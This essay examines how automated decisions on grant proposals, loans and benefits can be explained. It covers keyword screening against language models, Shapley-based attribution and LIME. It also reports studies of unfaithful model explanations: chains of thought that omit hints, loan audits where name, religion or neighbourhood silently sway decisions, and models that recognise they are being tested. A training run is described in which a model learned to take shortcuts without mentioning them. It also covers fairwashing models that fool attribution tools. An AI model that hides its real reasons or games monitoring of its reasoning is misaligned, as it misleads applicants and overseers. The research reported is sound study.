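A funder could avoid much of this difficulty by using a method simple enough to explain in full. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares such a method with a language model on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A committee had already chosen 323 of them for expert review and rejected the other 636.

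The simple method searched each proposal's objectives for words the researchers had chosen to reflect the programme's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology development. The language model classified the same objectives by whether they matched the programme's themes, and fixed rules then excluded proposals containing certain phrases.

The keyword method missed 68 of the 323 proposals that the committee had selected, while the language model missed 175, more than half. By the committee's standard, about one in nine of the keyword method's rejections was wrong, compared with one in four of the language model's. The language model let through slightly fewer unsuitable proposals, 96 against 115, but those mistakes do little harm because expert reviewers can still reject the proposals.

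This is good evidence against the system the researchers built, but weak evidence about language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model or give its date, and they say that performance may vary with the model and the instructions. The fixed exclusion rules may have caused some of the losses. The language-model system was also stricter overall, rejecting 715 proposals compared with the keyword method's 589, and a more lenient prompt might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also do not say whether they wrote the keyword list before or after seeing the committee's choices.

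The difference in explanation would remain even if a better language model outperformed the keyword method. A team that fails the keyword test could be given a complete and faithful reason, that its objectives contained none of the listed words. This would be a poor justification, since a project can concern policy without using the expected vocabulary, but a team that had written "governance" throughout could see the mistake at once and point it out. Nagarajappa and colleagues call such losses irrecoverable because nobody looks at the proposal again, but that is true only if the funder refuses to reconsider. The teams behind the 68 proposals wrongly rejected by the keyword method would have a much better argument for reconsideration than those behind the 175 wrongly rejected by the language model.

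Publishing the list would let later applicants copy the words into their proposals. This may be tolerable for a first check on whether a project fits the call, since experts read everything that passes.

### When the model writes a report

Unlike the "la Caixa" models or a keyword list, language models can give applicants a page of specific criticism. In its trial, Stanford Impact Labs obtained rankings and detailed reports on its proposals in two days for about $200. The AI matched human reviewers who were generalists rather than specialists in each proposal's subject.

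If the muscle-disease funder's model produced such a report on every proposal, the team in 140th place might learn that the model had rated its sample as too small, and could reply that it had recruited a large share of all known patients. This would help the team more than a chart with a spoke for methodology.

Even a sensible criticism may have had no influence on the ranking. Such a criticism could still help the applicant improve the proposal, but the funder should not present it as the reason for the rejection.

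MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects on social problems, tried using AI to help its reviewers. According to MIT Solve's *The future of grant making*, the tools were most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the competition's priorities, such as whether a proposal contained the required parts or concerned the right region. Written reasons for rejection are also easiest to verify on these points. If a project is rejected for being in the wrong country, the applicant can confirm or refute that with one sentence from the proposal, whereas a claim that the idea lacks novelty is much harder to check.

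Less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with the AI's help, while experienced ones used it more selectively. Human reviewers disagree a lot, so greater consistency may be an improvement, but reviewers would also become more consistent if they all deferred to the same mistaken report. A better test would be whether they kept more of the good proposals that the AI had marked down.

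### Half the proposals in one call

The British network CRANE shows what can happen when a funder describes its use of AI too vaguely. CRANE supports cyber security research with money from one of UKRI's research councils. In June 2026 it invited proposals for projects worth up to £50,000 each, with about £580,000 available in total. CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would decide the final ranking.

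In September it emerged that AI had eliminated half the proposals before a person looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE promised to reassess every application after criticism from academics.

An applicant would naturally have taken CRANE's description to mean that a reviewer would read her proposal, though it could be literally accurate if the panel ranked the proposals left after screening. CRANE published seven criteria for its reviewers and panel, including novelty and value for money, without saying whether the AI would apply them. Its applicants were unusually likely to notice, because it had invited research on topics including explainability and ways to stop people relying too heavily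 on automated advice.

The share of proposals removed also matters. "la Caixa" removed about a tenth of its proposals in 2025, after two people looked at each one, while CRANE's tool removed half without any such check. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) helps to show the difference. Yusuf had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 recent applications to two of UKRI's research councils. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average score from human reviewers, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

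If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.26, a funder that let the model remove the bottom tenth of proposals would lose 3 or 4 per cent of those that reviewers placed in their top tenth. Removing the bottom half would lose about 31 per cent of them. Gemma 3 is a small model from 2025, far behind the best now available, and CRANE may have used something better. But whichever model a funder uses, removing a larger share of proposals will usually remove more good ones, and more of the rejected teams will then have a legitimate complaint.

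Individual reviewers' scores also correlated weakly with one another, averaging 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and an individual reviewer. The gap was much wider at the final stage, where panel members' scores had a correlation of 0.38 with one another and 0.14 with the model's. Yusuf concludes that scores like the model's are too weak to replace expert panels, but might help to identify the weakest proposals for early rejection or take the place of one reviewer.

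Single scores were inaccurate, and the best results came from averaging the scores from ten runs with differently worded instructions. Averaging makes a rejection harder to explain. If a funder asked for reasons on every run, it would have ten reports on each proposal, which might make different criticisms, and no single report would explain the average. The funder could send applicants the criticisms that recurred in most of the runs, but it would still need to test whether those had affected the score.

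### What public funders allow

Large public funders have so far been more cautious than "la Caixa" or CRANE. By 2023 the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues attribute the bans to concerns about factual accuracy, confidentiality and bias.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues distinguish administrative work from judging a project's content, and the "la Caixa" system is hard to place in either category. The foundation presents its screening as an improved eligibility check, which would make it administrative. But its models predict the scores that experts would give, which is a judgement about content even at this early stage. A rejected team could reasonably expect the kind of reasons that go with such a judgement.

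In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October. UKRI aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031 while keeping human judgement central to funding decisions. One change is to explore AI-assisted assessment, beginning with a trial that will compare AI's conclusions on past applications with the reviewers' decisions. No applicant can lose a grant in this trial. But review panels often disagree among themselves, so a mismatch will not show whether the AI or the reviewers were right. UKRI could learn more by also checking whether the AI's written reasons would have helped past applicants spot mistakes.

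UKRI will also test early rejection by its own staff. Staff can at least say which requirement a proposal failed and answer questions about it, although they may know little about the science.

UKRI also plans to make more use of demand management, which could leave some researchers with no explanation from UKRI at all. Demand management usually means limiting how many applications each university may submit. Salmon (2026) notes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that each organisation could lead only one application for a recent doctoral scheme. The university then has to choose among its own researchers. According to an earlier review for UKRI, which Salmon cites, universities may have less experience of selection and may choose badly. If a university does not put a researcher forward, UKRI has no decision to explain to her, and any reasons have to come from her employer.

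## Can the reasons behind a credit or eligibility score be computed accurately?

Research funders mostly choose how much to explain, but American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, so they need to know which parts of an application lowered its score most. Working this out takes a few lines of arithmetic for the simplest models, but special software for models that use hundreds of features. With those larger models, the answer also depends on choices that neither the model nor the law fully determines.

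### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A points scorecard gives an applicant points for each feature and adds them up. It is interpretable, meaning a person can read and check the whole calculation. According to Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, developers usually set the points by sorting each feature into categories, such as bands of credit card use, and comparing how common each category is among borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who did not. They then multiply the result by a fitted weight to get the category's points.

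An invented scorecard with three features and no bands is enough to show how the reasons come out:

> Score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of dollars + 10 × years of credit history − 3 × percentage of card limit used

An applicant earns $40,000, has two years of credit history and uses 60 per cent of her card limit. She gains 160 points for income and 20 for history but loses 180 for card use, so she scores 300, and the bank refuses her.

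These points alone do not show the main reason for her low score. She gained 160 points for income, but that is a poor result if most people gain 240, so the bank has to compare her points with somebody else's.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Points behind | Average approved applicant | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
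| Years of history | 2 | 8 | 60 | 15 | 130 |
| Card limit used | 60% | 30% | 90 | 40% | 60 |
| Score | 300 | 530 | 230 | 650 | 350 |

The applicant lost the most points on card use when compared with the average applicant, but on income when compared with the average approved applicant. Both answers are correct for the same scorecard, because each explains the gap between her score and a different average.

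The law gives only partial help in choosing between them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. Under the official comments on Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant with the average for either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. The bank could therefore lawfully give card use as the main reason. It would have more trouble defending the comparison with all approved applicants, many of whom may be far above the passing score.

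The two examples date from 1982. In *Innovation spotlight*, a post it has since archived, the CFPB asked lenders to help it explore how the examples apply to AI models and how accurate the newer explanation methods are. With three features, the bank could avoid the problem by listing them all, but with several hundred, its choice of comparison can determine which ones the applicant hears about.

### Sharing out a complex score

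A scorecard is easy to explain because the effect of each feature does not depend on the others. Many newer credit models add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. In such a model, heavy card use might matter only for people with a short credit history. The two features then have a joint effect, and somebody has to decide how to divide it between them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. If we start with a successful applicant and shorten the credit history first, the score rises only when we then increase the card use, so card use appears to cause the whole increase. If we make the same changes in the opposite order, the credit history appears to cause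 it.

The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. It averages a feature's effect over every possible order. Here each feature has an effect of 0 in one order and 4 in the other, so each gets 2. For a model with n features, the share of feature k is:

> φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

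S is a set of features that does not include k, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the refused applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output when k is also given the applicant's value. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before k. (An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1.) The sum covers every possible set S.

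The shares always add up to the whole difference between the two applicants, and for a scorecard they also match the simple subtraction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the Shapley value for any model of this kind as the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. For the refused applicant's income, that is 4 × (40 − 60) = −80, or 80 points below the average applicant, as in the table.

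Feature attribution divides a model's score among its features. The most common software for it is SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. The exact calculation grows rapidly with the number of features. Sudjianto and Burakov sort their features into six groups, which requires 64 runs of the model for each comparison. With 652 separate features, the number of combinations has 197 digits, so the software has to approximate or use a shortcut designed for a particular type of model.

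### What it means to remove a feature

The formula requires the model's output with some features missing, but a model normally needs a value in every field. The software therefore "removes" a feature by replacing its value with another.

A bank can remove income from the calculation of a refused applicant's score by replacing it with another value. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the US bank Wells Fargo, copies the value from a chosen reference applicant. The bank could also use the average for all applicants, or the average for only those who resemble the refused applicant in everything else. Suppose she has two years of credit history and 60 per cent card use, and people with the same record earn $45,000 on average. Both averages count as removing her income, but her score rises by 80 points if the bank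 uses the general average of $60,000 and by only 20 if it uses $45,000.

Replacing features separately can also create people who could not exist. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three produces a contradictory record. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together, but the resulting reason is vaguer because it does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

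They also measured how much the choice of reference applicants matters. In a simulation, they trained a model on invented credit records and examined 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated most like that applicant. This switch changed the main reason for 32 per cent of the refused applicants. They had also written the formula that determined who defaulted, and using it instead of the model changed the main reason for only about 7 per cent. A lender with an excellent model could therefore still give many people a different main reason by changing the comparison group.

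In the most pronounced case, an applicant was more than 90 days late on one account and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 card limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payment was by far the largest reason, and card borrowing counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so card borrowing became the largest reason in that comparison.

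The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and this counted against her when she was compared with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that heavy card users with newer files were safer. If a lender's notice listed only "length of credit history", as American law allows, the applicant would surely assume, wrongly, that hers was too short, even though the notice accurately reported the model's reason.

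### Tests on credit records

Another common method, LIME, creates many artificial applicants similar to the refused one, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights become the explanation. The sum should approximate the model for applicants close to this one, even if the model behaves differently for others.

The largest independent comparison of such tools for credit is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. They used the records of more than 600,000 American consumers from 2009 to 2017. They built two simple models with 44 features, including a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They also built two complex models with 652 features, one using boosted decision trees and the other a neural network.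 Several companies' tools and some free software then had to list four reasons for each of 3,000 refusals.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the lists indirectly. For each refused applicant, they looked for the person most similar on the four listed features and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something outside the list must have mattered. They also counted how many of the four reasons two tools shared.

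| Test | Method | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes accepted (lower is better) | SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 9% | 4% |
| | LIME | 18% | 28% |
| | Four random features | 27% | 33% |
| Reasons two tools share, out of four | SHAP, features that raised the risk most | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| | LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than picking features at random, while the better SHAP tools did well. The set-up also mattered, because some SHAP tools chose the features with the largest effects in either direction and so could pick one that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, 24 per cent of look-alikes were accepted.

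The 4 per cent figure is good evidence that the listed features identify the kind of person the model refuses. It is weaker evidence that those four features account for the refusal, because people who match on four features usually also resemble each other in related ones. When the researchers improved only the four features listed by the better SHAP tools, the complex models accepted an average of just 13 per cent of the refused applicants.

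Even these better tools agreed on fewer than half of their reasons for the complex models. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a complex model may have separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different ones. Grouping features by the kind of information they contained raised agreement from 1.79 to 2.25 reasons out of four. Notices produced with different tools would still differ on nearly two of the four reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

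*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent test on credit risk, reports a similar result for features' overall importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.43. With just eight features, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. But LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked only eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would produce a third ranking that neither method supports.

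Thackshanaramana varied the model and kept SHAP as the explanation method. Across 24 datasets, SHAP ranked the features substantially differently in 35.4 per cent of comparisons between models that made the same predictions. The rankings differed more between tree-based and linear models than between models of the same type. The explanations may all be correct, since two models can reach the same answer by different routes. Two banks with the same data could therefore refuse the same borrower and truthfully give different main reasons. A bank that chooses a type of model for its accuracy probably doesn't notice that the choice also affects which reasons its customers receive.

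### Hiding a discriminatory rule

Developers can deliberately deceive attribution tools. In 2020 Slack and co-authors showed how a developer could exploit the artificial applicants that LIME and some versions of SHAP create, many of which have combinations of features that no real person would have. A developer can build a model that recognises these combinations and applies a harmless rule to them, but judges real people by race. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists SHAP as open to manipulation and LIME as open to "fairwashing", or making a biased model look fair.

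This matters most for a regulator who relies on a lender's own explanations to look for discrimination. The attack works only if the model can tell test records from real ones, so a regulator should also examine decisions on real applications.

An attribution can also miss discrimination when nobody is trying to hide it. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes Babaei and colleagues' analysis of US mortgage applications. According to Shapley values, race had fairly little influence in the full sample but a high influence among applications for large loans. The overall figure was accurate as an average, but a lender who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

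### Tests of faithfulness can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that when attributions differ, testing them does not always reveal which is most faithful, because accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

In one example, a model with four features gives an applicant a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and three tests evaluate them. The first test measures how well an explanation's numbers predict those four drops. The second keeps only the two features the explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the score is lost. The third removes those two features and again measures the loss.

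| Importance given to the four features | Error in predicting the drops (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its two most important features retains just 1 of the 20 points. Whether the second or third explanation does better depends on whether the tester keeps the top features or removes them.

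Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of features can be read in several ways. It could mean that the score depends on these features, that these features are enough to produce the score, or that the numbers attached to them predict how the score changes when each feature changes. An auditor has to decide which of these claims the applicant needs before choosing a test. I find this persuasive, and it means that a lender's statement that its explanations "passed a faithfulness test" is nearly worthless unless the lender names the test.

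They then ask how far US law settles these choices, using the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. They argue that the law requires the lender's actual reasons and also supports comparing the applicant with someone near the approval line, because a notice should explain why the bank refused her rather than accepted her and show her where she fell short. Nair and colleagues allow such a comparison, but their example uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every feature. The legal support is limited, though, because the official comments also accept a comparison with all applicants.

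The law does not specify how to divide joint effects between factors. Suppose the applicant whose short history and heavy card use together add 4 points to her risk score also has late payments, which add 3, and several recent credit applications, which add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the credit applications. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 points. If that figure is wrong in her credit file, she would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

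Ranking each feature by what would happen if it alone changed would solve this case but fail in others, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. The retired tenant might have too much in savings and also live with a close relative. Changing either fact alone would leave her ineligible, so neither would count as a reason under this ranking. The Shapley method would assign half the responsibility to each fact. For coded eligibility rules, listing every condition she failed is better than using either method.

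### Using only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks institutions should avoid most of these difficulties by not using such models for important decisions. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against adding explanations to a black box, a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. Rudin also thinks the promise of explanations encourages institutions to keep using models they should give up. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

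The argument that explanations match the model imperfectly is strongest against LIME, which substitutes a simpler model. A Shapley value can be an exact fact about a complex model, although it leaves out nearly everything else about that model. Interpretable models also require a choice of comparison, as the three-feature scorecard shows, but they let the applicant see the whole sum. If the bank gives card use as the main reason, she can work out that income would have been the main reason in a different comparison, and an adviser can check both.

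The main objection to simpler models is that they may predict less well, which would mean more wrong rejections or more bad loans. Blattner and colleagues provide some evidence. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, logistic regression, the simpler model, rated the defaulter as riskier 82.0 per cent of the time, and boosted trees did so 87.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A gap of five percentage points matters to a large lender and to the people it would wrongly refuse.

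But the comparison probably overstates how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, because the logistic regression used 44 features and the trees used 652. Participating companies also built six models from the same data, and the worst scored 84.4 per cent. One of the six, which used only 20 features and a method designed to be easier to interpret, was therefore at most 2.7 points behind the boosted trees. Its method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would satisfy Rudin. The researchers spent less effort on their own models than a lender would, and the records end in 2017, so the gap could be larger or smaller today.

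A bank can also compromise between a short scorecard and an unrestricted model by limiting how the model uses its features. Nair and colleagues recommend rules such as never letting more missed payments improve a score. They also show that if a model combines features only in pairs or threes, a bank can calculate each feature's share of the score with far fewer runs. These restrictions would prevent some of the strangest reasons, such as a long credit history counting against someone for no cause she could guess.

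For benefits, whether a readable model loses accuracy depends on what the software does. Checking whether savings exceed £16,000 involves no prediction, so a readable rule loses nothing. A readable model might be less accurate at predicting something, such as which claims are fraudulent or how much care a disabled person needs, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test on benefit data. The Idaho care formula shows that a readable model can still be a bad one, since its faults came from the records behind it. An agency that wants a complex model could first build the best scorecard it can from the same records and publish the difference in accuracy. If the scorecard is about as accurate, there is little reason to give claimants a score that nobody can check.

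## Can a language model report truthfully why it rejected an application?

A bank that uses a points scorecard can see why it refused an applicant by checking where the applicant lost points. It can't do this with a language model, which processes the text of an application through billions of multiplications, none of which stands for income or savings. A language model can, unlike a scorecard, write a fluent explanation of why it refused someone, but whether that explanation is true depends partly on when the model writes it and on whether the model made the decision at all.

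### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the model decides and then explains. The bank gives it the borrower's file, gets the answer "refuse" and asks why. Language models produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it, so the verdict is already fixed when the explanation begins. The model writes an explanation that fits the file and the verdict, and might defend an approval just as fluently if somebody had swapped the verdict first. ChatGPT's rationales for cancelling humanities grants were produced this way, since each had to start with yes or no. The explanation is faithful only if the facts it cites produced the verdict, and nothing in the procedure ensures this.

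The bank can instead have the model write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it decides. This reasoning can influence the verdict because the model generates the verdict from both the file and the reasoning. The reasoning is faithful only if it affects the verdict and includes every other important influence on it. But the model can still draw on the whole file when it decides, so a fact may influence the verdict without appearing in the reasoning, or may slant the reasoning without anyone noticing.

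Alternatively, another system can make the decision and the language model can just write the letter. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework of this type, in which conventional methods work out what drove a decision and a language model puts the result into plain words. The letter is faithful if the record of those factors is accurate and the language model neither adds nor omits a reason. This is much easier to check than a language model's account of its own decision. If the record shows that the borrower's defaults added 0.3 to his risk and his low income added 0.2, a letter that gives his job as the reason is wrong. But if the bank gives the language model only the file and the word "refused", the model has to guess why the other system refused him.

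### Changing one fact

When the language model itself decides, there is no record of its real reasons to compare with its explanation, so researchers test the explanation with an experiment. They give the model two versions of an application that differ in one fact. If the decisions differ, they check whether the explanations mention that fact.

Suppose an auditor changes only the applicant's name in 1,000 loan files, from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans.

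| | Approved with the second name | Refused with the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the first name | 560 | 60 |
| Refused with the first name | 20 | 360 |

The change flipped 80 decisions, and none of the explanations mentions a name. The name did not necessarily cause all 80, though, because language models often give different answers to the same question when asked twice. Random flips should go in each direction about equally often, but here 60 applicants lost the loan under the second name and only 20 gained it. The standard check, McNemar's test, uses only these two numbers:

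> (60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a result as high as 20 less than once in 100,000, so the name affected some decisions. If the effect was always against the second name, it probably caused about 40 of the flips and chance caused the other 40, but the auditor cannot tell which flips the name caused.

The explanations for those 40 refusals may contain no false statement. Each might cite a high debt-to-income ratio, and the applicant's ratio may well have been high. But the model approved the same person with the same ratio under another name, so the explanation left out a factor that changed the decision.

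The test finds only the influences that testers think to look for. A model whose decisions don't change with the applicant's name could still respond to neighbourhood or clumsy English. The test also misses a fact that counts slightly against everyone but never enough to change a decision. Changing one thing at a time is hard too, because a name also suggests a person's sex, age and class.

Testers can also start from the explanation and change whatever the model's reasoning called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes this kind of test. If the model gives the borrower's two defaults as its reason but still refuses him once they are removed from his application, that reason looks doubtful. It could still be true, since he may have had a second problem that was serious enough by itself.

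### From planted hints to real behaviour

The best-known early experiment appears in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and co-authors. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, or worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported the answer suggested by the cue mentioned the cue.

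Two years later, models trained to reason at length did better, but they still usually failed to mention hints that they had used. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the model had used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

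Loan files don't contain planted hints. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) came closer to real decisions by using a second language model to change one realistic detail in each question, such as a patient's symptom or a person's social group. Some of the explanations left out the influence of social stereotypes, and some answers to medical questions came with misleading claims about which evidence had mattered.

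*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started from odd behaviour in real conversations with chatbots. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. An investigating model tried various edits, and the error fell to 1 in 30 when it renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had caused the error, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

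The researchers then tested whether an AI predictor could better identify which edits would change a model's behaviour if it had tools for looking inside the model. They gave it three tools that translate the model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the fact and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one had caused the other. This is discouraging for a bank that hopes to verify a refusal by inspecting the model with these tools.

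Training helped somewhat more. Models that practised questions such as "If this were different, would your answer change?" got better at answering them, even in kinds of conversation they had not practised on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a warning from Hase and Potts about tests with planted hints. One training method raised scores by 35 percentage points on such a test but by only 2 on more ordinary questions.

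A funder that wants to know why its model rejected someone may do better to edit the model's input and see whether the decision changes than to ask the model. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, costs about one or two dollars, which is very little compared with a mortgage or a research grant. A bank would still have to decide which edits to try and which results to include in the rejection letter.

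### Audits of loan decisions

The most direct evidence about credit comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026). They asked seven models (Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4) to approve or reject 2,500 invented loan applications. To avoid relying on their own guesses, they had another language model read a few applications and suggest facts that might matter. They then added or removed each fact and checked whether the decision changed. They defined mentioning a fact broadly, so a model that wrote that religion was "not a factor" still counted as mentioning it.

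Adding one sentence about religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of files with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one file and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

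The same study also found that when one model left a factor out of its reasoning, other models often cited it openly. Open citation accounts for 83 per cent of the cases in which the researchers did not find a hidden influence. Citing a factor openly does not make it legitimate, but it allows the applicant to object.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made 8,373 copies that kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Four small, freely available models approved or denied each version and, for denials, chose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. The researchers compared the two versions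 separately for three groups in each of five states, giving 15 comparisons per model.

| Model | Comparisons with significantly more refusals in minority neighbourhoods | Comparisons with significantly more reasons per refusal there |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 14 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 12 |

The most extreme difference was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the copies. Mistral treated the two versions almost equally in its decisions, so an audit of those alone would have found little wrong. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version. That applicant would have had more to fix before reapplying, despite having the same finances.

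When the neighbourhood changed a decision, the model had almost no way to report this truthfully. The nine available reasons include debt, credit history and collateral but not the area's racial make-up, so only "other" clearly covered the real cause, and it gives an applicant no information. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and across the models the anti-bias instructions increased the disparity in the use of "other".

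These models are far weaker than the ones a large bank could now use, and the researchers stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright in every file. A subtler change can have no visible effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only applicants' names in 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. The study could have detected one, because it did detect disparities they had planted. The 80 flips in the invented example are therefore a larger effect than any this audit found.

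But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit as a test, and may behave differently when they do. The order of the candidates also had as large an effect as any demographic factor, and favoured whoever came first. This is a problem for a funder that asks a model to compare proposals side by side, because a rejection letter is unlikely to mention that the proposal was second on the list, just as the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the far right did not mention position.

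There is less evidence for benefits and grants. The nearest equivalent is an earlier audit of requests for charitable aid, which Vohra and Ravikiran re-examined. In that audit, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. The British and Indian studies of AI scoring for research grants measured how well models agreed with experts, which does not show whether the models gave their real reasons.

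A person's name can change a model's explanation even if it never changes the decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on hiring, medical, credit and legal cases in which only the name varied, and reports systematic differences in how models justified their decisions. Two loan applicants rejected for the same reasons might therefore get letters of different quality.

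### Training a model to sound right

A bank might respond by training its model to write better explanations, for example by penalising it whenever its written reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the neighbourhood, or by using it without mentioning it. A grader who sees only the text will reward both equally, so training can reinforce either one.

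*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent over the same run. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released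 model, and the task was not lending, but a model would face the same incentive if a lender graded its explanations by how acceptable they looked.

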